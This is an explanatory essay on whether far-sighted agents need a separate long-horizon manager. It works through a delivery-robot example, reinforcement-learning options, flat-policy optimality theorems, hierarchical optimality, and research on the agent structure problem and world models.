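# Does agency over time need a separate long-horizon manager?

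## What is agency over time, and what would a manager add to it?

Agency over time is the capacity to act now for the sake of results well in the future, and to keep doing so through all the small actions in between. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, another animal, a robot or a computer program. An agent with distant goals must keep a goal in force for hours or years and also produce its next action, often within a fraction of a second. One common design splits these jobs between a slow manager, which holds the long-term goal and hands out short assignments, and fast controllers, which carry them out. Researchers in several fields, who have not always meant the same thing by "need", have asked whether an agent needs this division or whether one undivided rule for acting can do both jobs.

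The example throughout is a delivery robot that leaves a depot at three in the afternoon with a parcel due across town by six. On the way it meets pedestrians, parked bicycles and kerbs, and it corrects its steering 20 times a second. That rate is realistic, since the *Controller Server* page in the manual for Nav2, a robot navigation package, gives 20 hertz as the default for the component that steers. Three hours at that rate comes to 216,000 steering decisions for one parcel.

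### States, actions, rewards and the horizon

The robot's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and remembers. The problem a policy has to solve is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a version in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent perceives the state of its environment and chooses an action; one step later it receives a numerical reward and faces a new state. For the robot, the state includes its position and heading, the battery charge, the time of day, the obstacles nearby and whether the parcel is still on board. The actions are steering angles and speeds. The reward might be 1 for a delivery before six, −1 for each collision and 0 the rest of the time.

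A state is "Markov" if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on that state and the present action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. A real robot's sensors do not supply the full state, since they cannot see around corners, for example, so a policy may also draw on memory.

The agent's objective is to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

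$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Its effect depends on how long a step is. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 82% of its value, and one a minute away keeps roughly six millionths. For the delivery to count at half its value when the robot leaves the depot, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9999968.

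The discount factor is one way to set an agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it considers consequences. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, under *Planning Horizon*, distinguishes several cases. A myopic agent looks one step ahead, and a finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of steps that isn't known in advance, and an infinite-horizon planner plans to go on forever. The delivery is an indefinite-horizon task, since the robot has to reach a place, the number of steps is unknown, and nothing after arrival enters the calculation. An agent's horizon is different from how long it runs, since a thermostat can work for twenty years with no horizon at all.

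### The two-level loop

The same textbook, under *Hierarchical Control*, describes a robot much like this one. Its top layer keeps a list of named places still to visit, converts the next one into coordinates and passes them to the layer below with a limit of 200 steps. The lower layer heads for the coordinates, turns left whenever a whisker sensor touches something, and reports back when it has arrived or used up its steps. The same loop would run as follows in the town.

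1. The manager reads the robot's position and the clock and sets a subgoal, an intermediate state on the way to the final goal. Say it is the near end of the bridge.
2. It sends the coordinates to the controller with a time limit of twenty minutes, and waits.
3. The controller steers 20 times a second, towards the bridge where the way is clear and round whatever blocks it. It has no information about the customer or the deadline.
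4. After every step the controller checks its termination condition, the rule that says when it hands the decision back. In this case the condition holds if the robot has reached the bridge or the twenty minutes are over.
5. Once the condition holds, control returns to the manager, together with a report of whether the robot arrived. The manager sets the next subgoal.

Sutton and colleagues formalized the middle of this loop as an option, a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start (for "go to the bridge", any street on the near bank). The policy $\pi$ chooses the actions while the option lasts. The termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the option ends in each state, for instance 1 at the bridge and 0 on the streets leading to it. If $\beta$ depends only on the current state, and that state doesn't record when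 the option began, the option cannot stop at a time limit. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose decisions depend on everything that has happened since they started. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step. The manager is then a policy over options, and it chooses among them much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions.

Making fewer decisions does not by itself reduce how much the delivery is discounted. It would if the manager discounted once per decision. With six decisions in the afternoon and a discount factor of 0.99, the delivery would be worth about 94% of its full value at the start. In the options formalism, however, the discount applies at every low-level time step while an option lasts.

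Systems differ in when the manager makes decisions. In the scheme above, it decides at irregular intervals because some stages take longer than others. Other systems use fixed intervals. In *S3* (2026), a paper on choosing stable subgoals, the high-level policy sets a new subgoal every fixed number of steps, and the low-level policy earns reward for getting close to it.

The manager may not have to wait for the termination condition before choosing again. Suppose the bridge closes while the robot is still ten minutes away. A manager that waits may learn of the closure only when the time limit expires, whereas one that can choose again at every step can send the robot to another crossing immediately. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in a small grid world where each step carries a one-point penalty. The expected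 total penalty was 12 points when the manager had to wait, 11 when the same manager could choose again at each step, and 8 when its policy was also optimised for choosing that way. Cutting a controller short like this is one form of override, in which another part of the system selects an action to replace the one the controller would have taken. However, a manager that reconsiders 20 times a second loses most of what made it the slow part of the system.

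### The same journey without a manager

A flat policy chooses each elementary action directly, and no separate part sets subgoals for it. The simplest version is an enormous table with a steering angle for every state. Following the table takes the robot across the bridge and on to the customer's door, even though no entry sets the bridge as a goal. "First to the bridge, then to the market" is an observer's summary of the route.

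Another way to get a flat policy is to start from the two-level robot and flatten it. Any policy over options determines a policy over single actions, as Sutton and colleagues point out. There is a catch. In the market square a robot on its way to the bridge turns left, and a robot on its way to a charging point turns right, so the current state does not settle the action. The flattened policy also has to keep track of which option is in force. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by treating the active option as part of the agent's memory. With that one extra item the flat policy can issue the same steering commands as the two-level robot, step for step, and nobody watching from the pavement could tell them apart. (That a flat policy can also be the best possible one in an MDP is a theorem, which the next section takes up.)

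### A separate manager or a functional hierarchy

The flattened robot shows that "hierarchical" can mean two things. A separate manager is a component with its own state, parameters or update rate that an engineer could remove or replace while keeping the controllers. A functional hierarchy requires only that behaviour or internal activity be organised on two or more timescales, whatever produces it. Nav2 has a separate manager. Its *navigation servers* page describes one component that computes a path across the whole map and a controller that follows that path using a view of the robot's immediate surroundings. An engineer can replace the path planner with a better one, and the controller still works.

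Yamashita and Tani (2008), in *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, trained one neural network to run a small humanoid robot through five tasks, such as lifting a block three times or clapping its hands. Some of the network's internal units changed quickly (a time constant of 5) and others slowly (a time constant of 70). The fast units came to represent reusable pieces of movement, and the slow units came to represent the order of those pieces. The network had no separate modules for the movements and no switch to select among them, so this is a functional hierarchy without an obvious manager. But the distinction is blurred here, because the designers fixed the two time constants in advance and someone could argue that a group of slow units is effectively a manager.

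Many disputes about managers arise because people infer the stronger notion from the weaker one. People can describe "going on vacation" as packing, loading the car and driving to a city, each with smaller steps inside it. de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel (2014), in *Everyday robotic action*, note that many authors have taken such descriptions to imply that the control of action is hierarchical too. That conclusion needs a separate argument, since the paving-stone robot's trip also divides into legs and the legs into turns. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, a paper on the evolution of brains, distinguishes hierarchies of containment from hierarchies of control. In a hierarchy of containment, wholes consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts. Every journey has this structure, whatever steers it. In a hierarchy of control, each higher unit commands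 the units below it.

In machine-learning usage, a system without a separate manager module can still be hierarchical. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning (learning from reward with the help of options, subgoals and the like), holds that a system is hierarchical because of its algorithm, not its architecture. A single network can therefore qualify even if its options are encoded only implicitly in its parameters. This means that a paper reporting success with a "hierarchical" agent may offer no evidence about separate managers.

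### Four senses of "needed"

The claim that the robot needs a manager could mean any of four things, and accepting one gives little reason to accept or reject the others.

The claim may mean that the behaviour is impossible without a manager. On this reading, no flat policy with the same sensors and memory could get the parcel across town by six, however good its training or fast its processor. Philosophers of action care most about this reading, because they ask whether acting for a distant end requires a distinct state of planning or intending, beyond a readiness to take the right step at each moment.

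It may instead be about learning. A robot that starts out steering at random will almost certainly not reach the customer's door within three hours, so it will collect no reward for delivery and have very little to learn from. It is much more likely to reach a subgoal two streets away by chance. Machine-learning researchers focus on this sense, and want to know whether subgoals and options let an agent learn from less experience. A manager could be necessary for learning but not afterwards, if an engineer copied the finished behaviour into a flat policy and removed the manager.

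A robot might also need a separate manager because of physical limits. At 20 decisions a second, the robot has 50 milliseconds for each. If working out a route takes two seconds, a robot that did all its computing in one sequence would miss 40 steering corrections every time it replanned, and at walking pace it would travel nearly three metres during that time. The textbook on computational agents rejects a single reasoning engine between sensors and motors partly because it is "too slow". Control engineers ask about need in this sense, and their answer can change with the hardware.

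The last sense of need is about keeping long-term aims from being undone by short-term ones. At three o'clock, the robot's calculation may rank a delivery at six above a recharging stop at half past five. At half past five, next to the charger, the ranking may have flipped, though only the time has changed. Only some ways of discounting produce such reversals. Economists call the effect time inconsistency, and they ask whether an agent must have some part or device that holds it to its earlier ranking. A manager with the power to override could do that for the robot, provided the manager's own ranking does not flip too.

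## Can one policy do everything a manager and its controllers do?

In principle, it can. If the robot's sensors supply the full state, some flat policy without memory earns at least as much reward as any combination of manager and controllers. To copy a particular two-level robot's behaviour exactly, however, a flat policy needs a modest amount of memory. Both results establish that such policies exist, but not how to find them or how large they would be.

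### The best policy can be flat

The first result is a standard theorem, usually cited to Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a policy that always picks the same action in a given state and does at least as well as any other policy from every starting state. The other policies include those that choose at random and those that remember everything since the start, so the theorem covers every two-level agent. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) gives a proof of the result that a computer can check, based on two chapters of Puterman's book.

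The course notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* give the intuition that the system looks the same from one time step onwards as it does from the next. In the market square, the two-level robot's turn depended on its current subgoal, but the battery charge, the time of day and the parcel are all part of the state. If the robot is in exactly the same state on two occasions, it faces the same possible futures, with the same probabilities and rewards, so the better turn is the same both times. A robot that turns different ways on the two occasions is therefore either choosing between equally good turns or choosing a worse turn on one of them.

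To turn this into a proof, let $v^*(s)$ be the most that any policy whatever can achieve, in expected discounted reward, starting from state $s$. This quantity satisfies

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_a(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\, v^*(s') \Big\}$$

where $r_a(s)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ and $P_a(s,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The equation holds because any policy has to start with some action, and whatever it does afterwards can be worth no more than $v^*(s')$. Now consider the flat policy that picks a maximising action in every state. Following it for one step and then doing as well as possible yields $v^*$. Following it for two steps and then doing as well as possible also yields $v^*$, and so on for any number $n$. Whatever happens after step $n$ counts for at most $\gamma^n$ times some fixed amount, which shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows.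 So following the policy forever yields $v^*$ as well.

Policies with memory get a separate treatment in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, and it brings out a limit of the result. Fix a policy and a starting point, and add up how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted:

$$\nu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(S_t = s,\, A_t = a)$$

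The policy's value is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its reward. A memoryless policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_b \nu(s,b)$ has the same totals and therefore the same value. If the two-level robot turns left on 70% of its discounted visits to some state, the memoryless one turns left there with probability 0.7.

The two robots earn the same on average, but they don't behave the same. A robot that always turned left on its first visit and right on its second has become one that sometimes turns left twice. The match also holds only for the chosen starting point, and RL Theory warns that a single memoryless policy may be unable to match a policy with memory from every state at once. (The optimal policy has no such problem, since nothing beats it from anywhere.)

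*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a hierarchy has "no theoretical representational benefit" in Markovian systems. It attributes most of hierarchy's practical advantage to better exploration during learning.

The theorem helps only a little in building the robot. With ten steering angles and a thousand states, there are $10^{1000}$ deterministic flat policies. Dynamic programming avoids searching through them, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and $1/(1-\gamma)$. But a street full of pedestrians has an astronomical number of states, and for a delivery three hours away, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is more than 300,000.

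### Folding the manager into memory

The flattened robot could copy a two-level one by remembering the current subgoal. If subgoals have time limits, it also needs a count of the steps since the subgoal was set. The two-level robot has three rules. The manager's rule $\mu(g \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing subgoal $g$ in state $s$. The controller's rule $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ gives the probability of each steering action $a$. The termination rule $\beta(s,g,k)$ gives the probability that a subgoal set $k$ steps ago ends now. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses the same rules to state the options framework, but without the step count $k$.

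The single policy stores the current subgoal $g$ and the number of steps $k$ since $g$ was set. At each step it does the following.

1. It reads the state $s$ and the stored pair $(g,k)$.
2. With probability $\beta(s,g,k)$ it draws a new subgoal from $\mu$ and resets $k$ to 0. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
3. It draws a steering action from $\pi$, given the state and the subgoal now in force.
4. It stores the subgoal and $k+1$.

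All of this is one function from the state and the memory to an action and a new memory:

$$F(a, g', k' \mid s, g, k) = \pi(a \mid s, g')\,\Big[(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}\{g'=g,\ k'=k+1\} + \beta\,\mu(g' \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\{k'=1\}\Big]$$

Here $\beta$ is short for $\beta(s,g,k)$, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. To start the robot, the engineer stores a dummy subgoal that ends immediately. *DAC* (2019), a paper on learning options, uses the same technique, treating each state-option pair as a new state to turn a two-level agent into ordinary MDPs.

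The copy is exact, in that every possible afternoon has the same probability for both robots. At the first step, both draw a subgoal and an action from the same probabilities. If every history up to some step has the same probability for both, so does every history one step longer, because they draw the next subgoal and action from the same probabilities and the town responds to both in the same way. By induction, this holds for the whole afternoon.

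The memory required is small. A twenty-minute limit at 20 steps a second is 24,000 steps. With six possible subgoals, that makes 144,000 different memory contents, any one of which fits into 18 bits.

A function like this is called a finite-state controller. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the stochastic version as a rule that maps an internal state and an observation to a probability distribution over next internal states and actions. The construction extends to more than two levels. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) runs a hierarchy of tasks the way a computer runs nested subroutines, with a stack that lists the tasks in progress. He points out that one can treat the stack's contents as part of the state. The whole hierarchy is then a single mapping from state and stack to an elementary action.

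The translation also works in the other direction. As Zhou and Kao (2025) observe in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, a flat policy for reaching a goal is a two-level policy whose manager always passes on the final goal unchanged. Without restrictions on the memory or the controllers, each design can do anything the other can, so expressive power gives no reason to prefer either.

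### Is the stored subgoal a manager under another name?

An obvious objection is that the construction removes nothing. The formula for $F$ is a product, and the bracket on the right has the manager's function. An engineer who programs $F$ in that form can still replace $\mu$ with another rule for choosing subgoals and leave $\pi$ unchanged, so that robot has a separate manager even if all its code is in one file.

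However, the product is only one way of computing $F$. The engineer could instead write a table that gives the next action and the next memory for every combination of state and memory, and the robot would move exactly as before. But each row in which the subgoal changes would contain both the choice of subgoal and the next steering command, so replacing those rows would mean supplying new steering as well. A network trained to imitate the table might use all its parameters for both choosing subgoals and steering, leaving no separate set of parts to replace.

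Even the table version has a subgoal. If someone overwrites "bridge" with "charger" in the robot's memory, the robot will head for the charger. The entry changes perhaps six times in an afternoon while the steering changes 20 times a second, so the robot still has a functional hierarchy. It just doesn't have a replaceable component that chooses the subgoals.

Sometimes the robot doesn't need the subgoal entry either. An engineer can merge two memory contents if they lead to the same behaviour from then on, whatever the robot meets. If the robot observes the full state and only the reward matters, the theorem allows a policy with no memory, so the robot stores nothing that an observer could read as "bridge". *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) counts such a policy as a controller with a single memory node.

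I think the complaint is therefore half right.

The construction proves that the behaviour does not require a separate manager. But the engineer put something like a subgoal into the memory by hand, so the construction does not prove that the behaviour would arise without one. A later section examines the evidence on whether trained networks form such memory entries on their own.

### How a hierarchy can lower the best attainable result

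A flat policy can always match a hierarchy, but a hierarchy with fixed subtasks may earn less reward than the best flat policy. Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimality for hierarchies. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy permits. A recursively optimal policy meets a weaker condition, that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask given the policies of the subtasks below it. This condition does not require a subtask to end in a state that suits the next one.

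Suppose the depot has two doors. The near door is 2 steps from the robot and 10 steps from the goal. The far door is 4 steps from the robot and 5 steps from the goal. The robot loses one point per step. The manager sets the subgoal "leave the room", and training rewards the controller for leaving as fast as possible through either door.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from door to goal | Total steps | Controller's score if both doors count the same | Controller's score if each door carries its remaining cost |
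|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 12 | −2 | −12 |
| Far | 4 | 5 | 9 | −4 | −9 |

The controller takes the near door, because −2 is better than −4, and the journey takes 12 steps. A flat optimal policy takes the far door and finishes in 9. The two-level robot is still recursively optimal, because it takes the shortest route out of the room and then the shortest route from there. It takes three extra steps because of how the subgoal was defined.

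The last column shows the remedy, which is to penalize the controller according to the door where it ends. If the designer sets a penalty of 10 points for the near door and 5 for the far one, the far door gives the controller the better score. In Dietterich's version of the example, a grid maze with two rooms, the right penalties make the recursively optimal policy optimal overall. But to set them, the designer has to know the value of ending at each door, which depends on the rest of the journey. An algorithm can start with guesses and correct them, but it then has to solve the hierarchical problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the flat problem once.

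A manager with separate subgoals for the two doors would also get the robot to the goal in 9 steps, so the example counts against loosely specified subgoals more than against managers. Dietterich says earlier researchers missed the problem because each of their subtasks could end in only one state.

Designers accept the weaker standard because it lets them reuse controllers. A controller for leaving the room that ignores the destination can be used for every delivery. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes the alternative, a policy that picks the exit that minimises total travelling time to the destination. The exit controller then needs the destination as an input, and a solution learned for one customer may be wrong for the next.

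A badly defined subtask can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than wasting three steps. Dietterich lets the robot in the maze move back west and lets the second subtask end either at the goal or at a door out of the second room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room. Its task there is again to leave, so it moves back and forth between the rooms forever.

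Even a hierarchically optimal policy can perform worse than the best flat one. A hierarchy may forbid certain actions during a subtask, and it normally makes each controller run until its termination condition holds. If every subgoal lies at the centre of a square, the robot has to visit the centre even when cutting the corner would be quicker. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues (1998) proved a theorem about the improvement from switching flexibly among given controllers, and the grid world of Liu and Jing showed the same kind of gain. A designer can remove the remaining loss by also letting the manager choose elementary actions directly. The system can then learn the optimal policy, but the manager may end up making every small decision itself.

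### When the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the policy receives the full state. Suppose instead that the robot has to ring a doorbell once and then wait, but can't sense whether it has already rung. A memoryless policy has to treat the two situations alike, but one bit of memory is enough to distinguish them.

A manager can't always supply that bit, even though the option in force is itself a kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets* (2017) shows this with a task in which the agent must produce the letters A and B alternately while the observation never changes. A finite-state controller does this easily, but ordinary options with memoryless policies cannot. An option that lasts several steps can't alternate between letters, and if every option lasts one step, the manager has no record of which one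 came before. In this comparison, the single policy with memory is strictly more capable than the two-level agent without it. A manager that remembered its last choice would also succeed, so the task requires memory, which the designer could put at either level.

More generally, a policy can act on the probabilities of the hidden states, calculated from everything observed so far. Those probabilities restore the Markov property, and a flat policy that uses them can again be optimal. Tracking them exactly may take far more than one bit.

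As far as what a policy can express, the strongest case for hierarchy comes from limits on size. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) studies finite-state machines that record which stage of a task an agent has reached and can call one another like subroutines. Every hierarchy of these machines has a flat equivalent, but the flat machine's size can grow exponentially with the height of the hierarchy. For example, if a hierarchy has ten levels and each machine calls the one below it twice, the lowest machine runs 512 times. The hierarchy stores that machine once, while a flat machine that writes out every stage needs 512 copies, because each run leads to something different. In the paper's experiments, learning the hierarchical version could take a few seconds, but learning the flat equivalent was often infeasible.

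However, the growth comes from writing out every stage separately. A single policy can store one bit per level to record whether the first or the second call is in progress, and use the same instructions for all 512 runs. Sharing instructions keeps the policy small, and it amounts to a functional hierarchy. Dietterich's taxi problem shows the same reduction on a small scale. A taxi on a grid of 25 squares has to fetch a passenger and deliver them to one of four places, which gives 500 states, each with its own entry in a flat table. A routine for driving to a named place needs only 100 entries, one for each combination of square and target, and works for both fetching and delivering.

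Depth raises a similar issue, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only so many successive calculations before each action. If choosing a route takes more than that, the network has to spread the work over several steps and store the intermediate result, which could naturally be a subgoal. But the part that stores the result doesn't have to be separate from the part that steers.

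In practice, a flat network of ordinary size can represent the behaviour needed for at least some tasks. Zhou and Kao trained single flat policies on 20 datasets of simulated movement and manipulation, and report that their method matched or surpassed every method they compared it with, including a leading hierarchical one. They used subgoals during training, but the finished policy receives only the current state and the final goal.

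The theorem's remaining assumption is that one reward function and one discount factor apply throughout. A goal that changes from outside still fits this assumption. If the customer may phone with a new address, the engineer adds the current address to the state and the chance of a call to the transition probabilities. The assumption fails if the robot itself ranks the same outcomes differently as they come closer. In the equation for $v^*$, the term $v^*(s')$ is what the robot will collect if it keeps choosing by the same standard. If it applies a different standard at half past five, beside the charger, it will not collect that amount, so the calculation made at three o'clock relied on a wrong prediction. The flat policy that is best by the three o'clock standard still exists, but the robot will stop following it partway through.

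## Does far-sighted behaviour show that there is a planner inside?

A flat policy can copy a robot that has a manager, so nobody can tell from the deliveries alone whether the robot has one. Reliable deliveries across many towns, addresses and traffic conditions might still be evidence that the robot contains a planner, meaning a process that predicts where different actions lead and picks one that serves the goal. The known theorems partly support this inference. They show that an agent that does well at many goals with many steps must carry information about how its surroundings respond to its actions, but not that the agent plans with that information or that a separate component does the planning.

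A system can also have a planner without having a manager. A robot could predict the result of each steering angle, choose the best and repeat this 50 milliseconds later, without setting a subgoal for any other part of the system. Anyone who infers a manager from far-sighted behaviour therefore has to show that the behaviour depends on a model of the world, that a planner uses this model, and that the system has a part that directs other parts.

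### Garrabrant's question

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He tentatively defined a system with an agent-like architecture as one that has a world model and a goal, and searches its possible outputs for one that leads to the goal according to the model. Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, gives its history on the page *Agent structure problem*.

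One counterexample is a lookup table with a row for every possible sequence of observations and the action to take after it. The table could behave exactly like a planner without predicting anything, but it would be enormous. If the robot received a single yes-or-no observation 20 times a second, the table would need about a million rows to cover every possible first second and about $10^{361}$ to cover every possible first minute.

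Garrabrant did not count the table as a direct counterexample, because somebody has to fill it in, and that may require an agent-like search for good actions. Even if a short program printed every possible table, finding the good one might take the same search. He therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. He compared the claim to saying that correlation does imply causation, presumably in the sense that every real correlation has some cause behind it, even if neither thing caused the other.

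This concession makes the claim weaker evidence about what is inside the robot. The flattened robot of the last section has a manager in its causal history, because an engineer designed the two-level version first. The *Sphex* wasp is a natural example. It always responds to the same stimulus with the same routine, and if anything searched for that routine, it was evolution, over many generations of wasps. Someone who counts evolution as the planner can keep the claim, but then the wasp's behaviour no longer shows that there is a planner inside the wasp.

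Garrabrant himself mostly doubted that any definitions would make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original question. Very broad definitions do make it true, but they also apply to many things that nobody would call agents. If a "world model" is anything that carries information about the world, and "search" is any process that yields information about outcomes, then anything that reliably produces a specific result involves both.

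### Attempts to state a conjecture

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) posed a more demanding version of the question. It concerns systems that robustly steer far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. The parcel, for example, could end up anywhere in town but always ends up at the right door. Wentworth hoped to show that such a system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or better at steering.

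Wentworth's "search process" is a bounded part of a system that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan. Apart from random noise, it has no other interaction with the rest of the system. A robot with a replaceable part like this would come close to having a separate manager, and would fully have one if faster parts then carried out the plan.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint argued that the best agents can't all be built this way. He compared two agents. The first works out a world model through small successive improvements, then improves its plan the same way. The second starts with any plan and repeatedly draws several candidate world models at random, scores how well each fits the observations, and adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to models with higher scores. In the limit,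 the second agent should arrive at the same plan as the first. Yet it never stores a best current model, and someone who had only its machine code might be unable to tell which part was modelling and which was planning.

Another commenter asked whether scoring the candidates is still a kind of modelling, separate from planning. That seems right for the program as Flint described it, though he suspected that he could mix the two further. More importantly, the alternative agent generally needs more computation. Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. Such a proof would support a separate planner when computation is limited, but it wouldn't show that far-sighted behaviour is impossible without one.

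Altair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to write the claim down mathematically. Their working idea of agent structure is a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. They imagine running every policy $\pi$ in every environment of some large class up to time $t$, and keeping those that perform well enough and have a short enough description:

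$$\mathrm{POL}(t,r,n) = \{\pi \mid \mathrm{perf}(\pi,t) \ge r,\ \mathrm{len}(\pi) \le n\}$$

Here $r$ is the required performance and $n$ is the maximum permitted length. The limit on length excludes giant lookup tables, because a table is roughly the longest way to describe any given behaviour. The hope is that every remaining policy has a high degree of agent structure, and that the lowest degree among them rises as the test becomes longer and stricter.

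The environments have to be varied, or a policy could succeed with simple tricks instead of planning. If every environment is a maze without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out without planning. A robot that delivers to one address along one street could also do well with a few fixed reactions.

Altair and colleagues acknowledge that this is not yet a conjecture, since "degree of agent structure" has no definition. They would equally welcome a disproof, which would be a policy with robustly high performance and no agent structure. The limit on length is the most important part of the proposal for the question of managers, because behaviour alone can't distinguish the two-level robot from its flattened copy. An argument based on size or computing time as well as behaviour might be able to.

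### What the theorems prove

The oldest relevant result is the good regulator theorem, where a regulator is a device that keeps some system in a desired condition. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that its structure matches the system's part for part.

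*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves much less than its title suggests. Its theorem shows, under several strong assumptions, that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The "model" is this assignment of actions to states, and it may even assign the same action to every state. If driving straight ahead were always the right thing to do, a robot that could only drive straight would count as a model of the town. Wentworth gives the theorem "zero credit" towards the agent structure problem because it concerns only behaviour.

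Richens and colleagues proved a more substantial result about agents that can pursue many goals. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other, which excludes accidents from which the robot could never recover. A goal is a sequence of conditions, such as "reach the bridge, then the market", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of conditions in the longest sequence. They call these conditions sub-goals, but the conditions are part of the task given to the agent, so no manager inside it has to set them.

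The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have. From the policy of any such agent, an outsider can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

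The proof uses bets. Suppose the robot skids 30% of the times it takes a certain icy corner at full speed. The outsider offers it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: take the corner 100 times and skid at most $r$ times, or take it 100 times and skid more than $r$ times. The robot's policy shows which of the two it is attempting. If $r$ is 10, a competent robot goes for "more than 10", and if $r$ is 60, it goes for "at most 60". An optimal robot switches when $r$ reaches 30, the median number of skids, so the outsider can infer a probability of about 0.3 without watching the robot drive. A suboptimal robot may switch a little early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

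Suppose the true probability is 0.3. If the robot succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy ($\delta$ = 0.1) on goals of depth $n$ = 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. If the robot may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy ($\delta$ = 0.9), the limit rises to 0.2, but it falls to 0.02 if the robot meets the same standard on goals of depth 10,001. Competence over long sequences therefore requires accurate information about the world, even in an agent that usually fails. Rare events are an exception. With $\delta$ = 0.1 and $n$ = 101, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be nearly five times the probability itself.

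A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their next action. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, an outsider can learn nothing from its policy about the size of any transition probability, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. For example, it will brake rather than swerve whether the respective chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

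Controllers, like the manager, may have a world model. A controller that steers to the bridge over twenty minutes isn't pursuing only immediate goals, so the theorem applies to it too if it can pursue enough different goals of that kind.

The theorem also holds for any architecture, so it can't reveal which one an agent has. The procedure extracts the same map of the town from the two-level robot and the flattened copy. It would also extract the map from a lookup table with rows for enough goals. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorem makes that idea precise for general agents, but it doesn't show that the model is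 a separate component.

The paper's experiment suggests that the theorem's strict assumptions aren't essential for recovering a model. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

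A robot with a single goal falls outside the theorem, but its policy still carries information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the amount in an optimal policy at $n \log m$ bits, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For a thousand states and ten steering angles, that is about 3,300 bits, the number needed to specify one of the $10^{1000}$ deterministic flat policies. The result gives the amount of information but doesn't show in what form an agent stores it.

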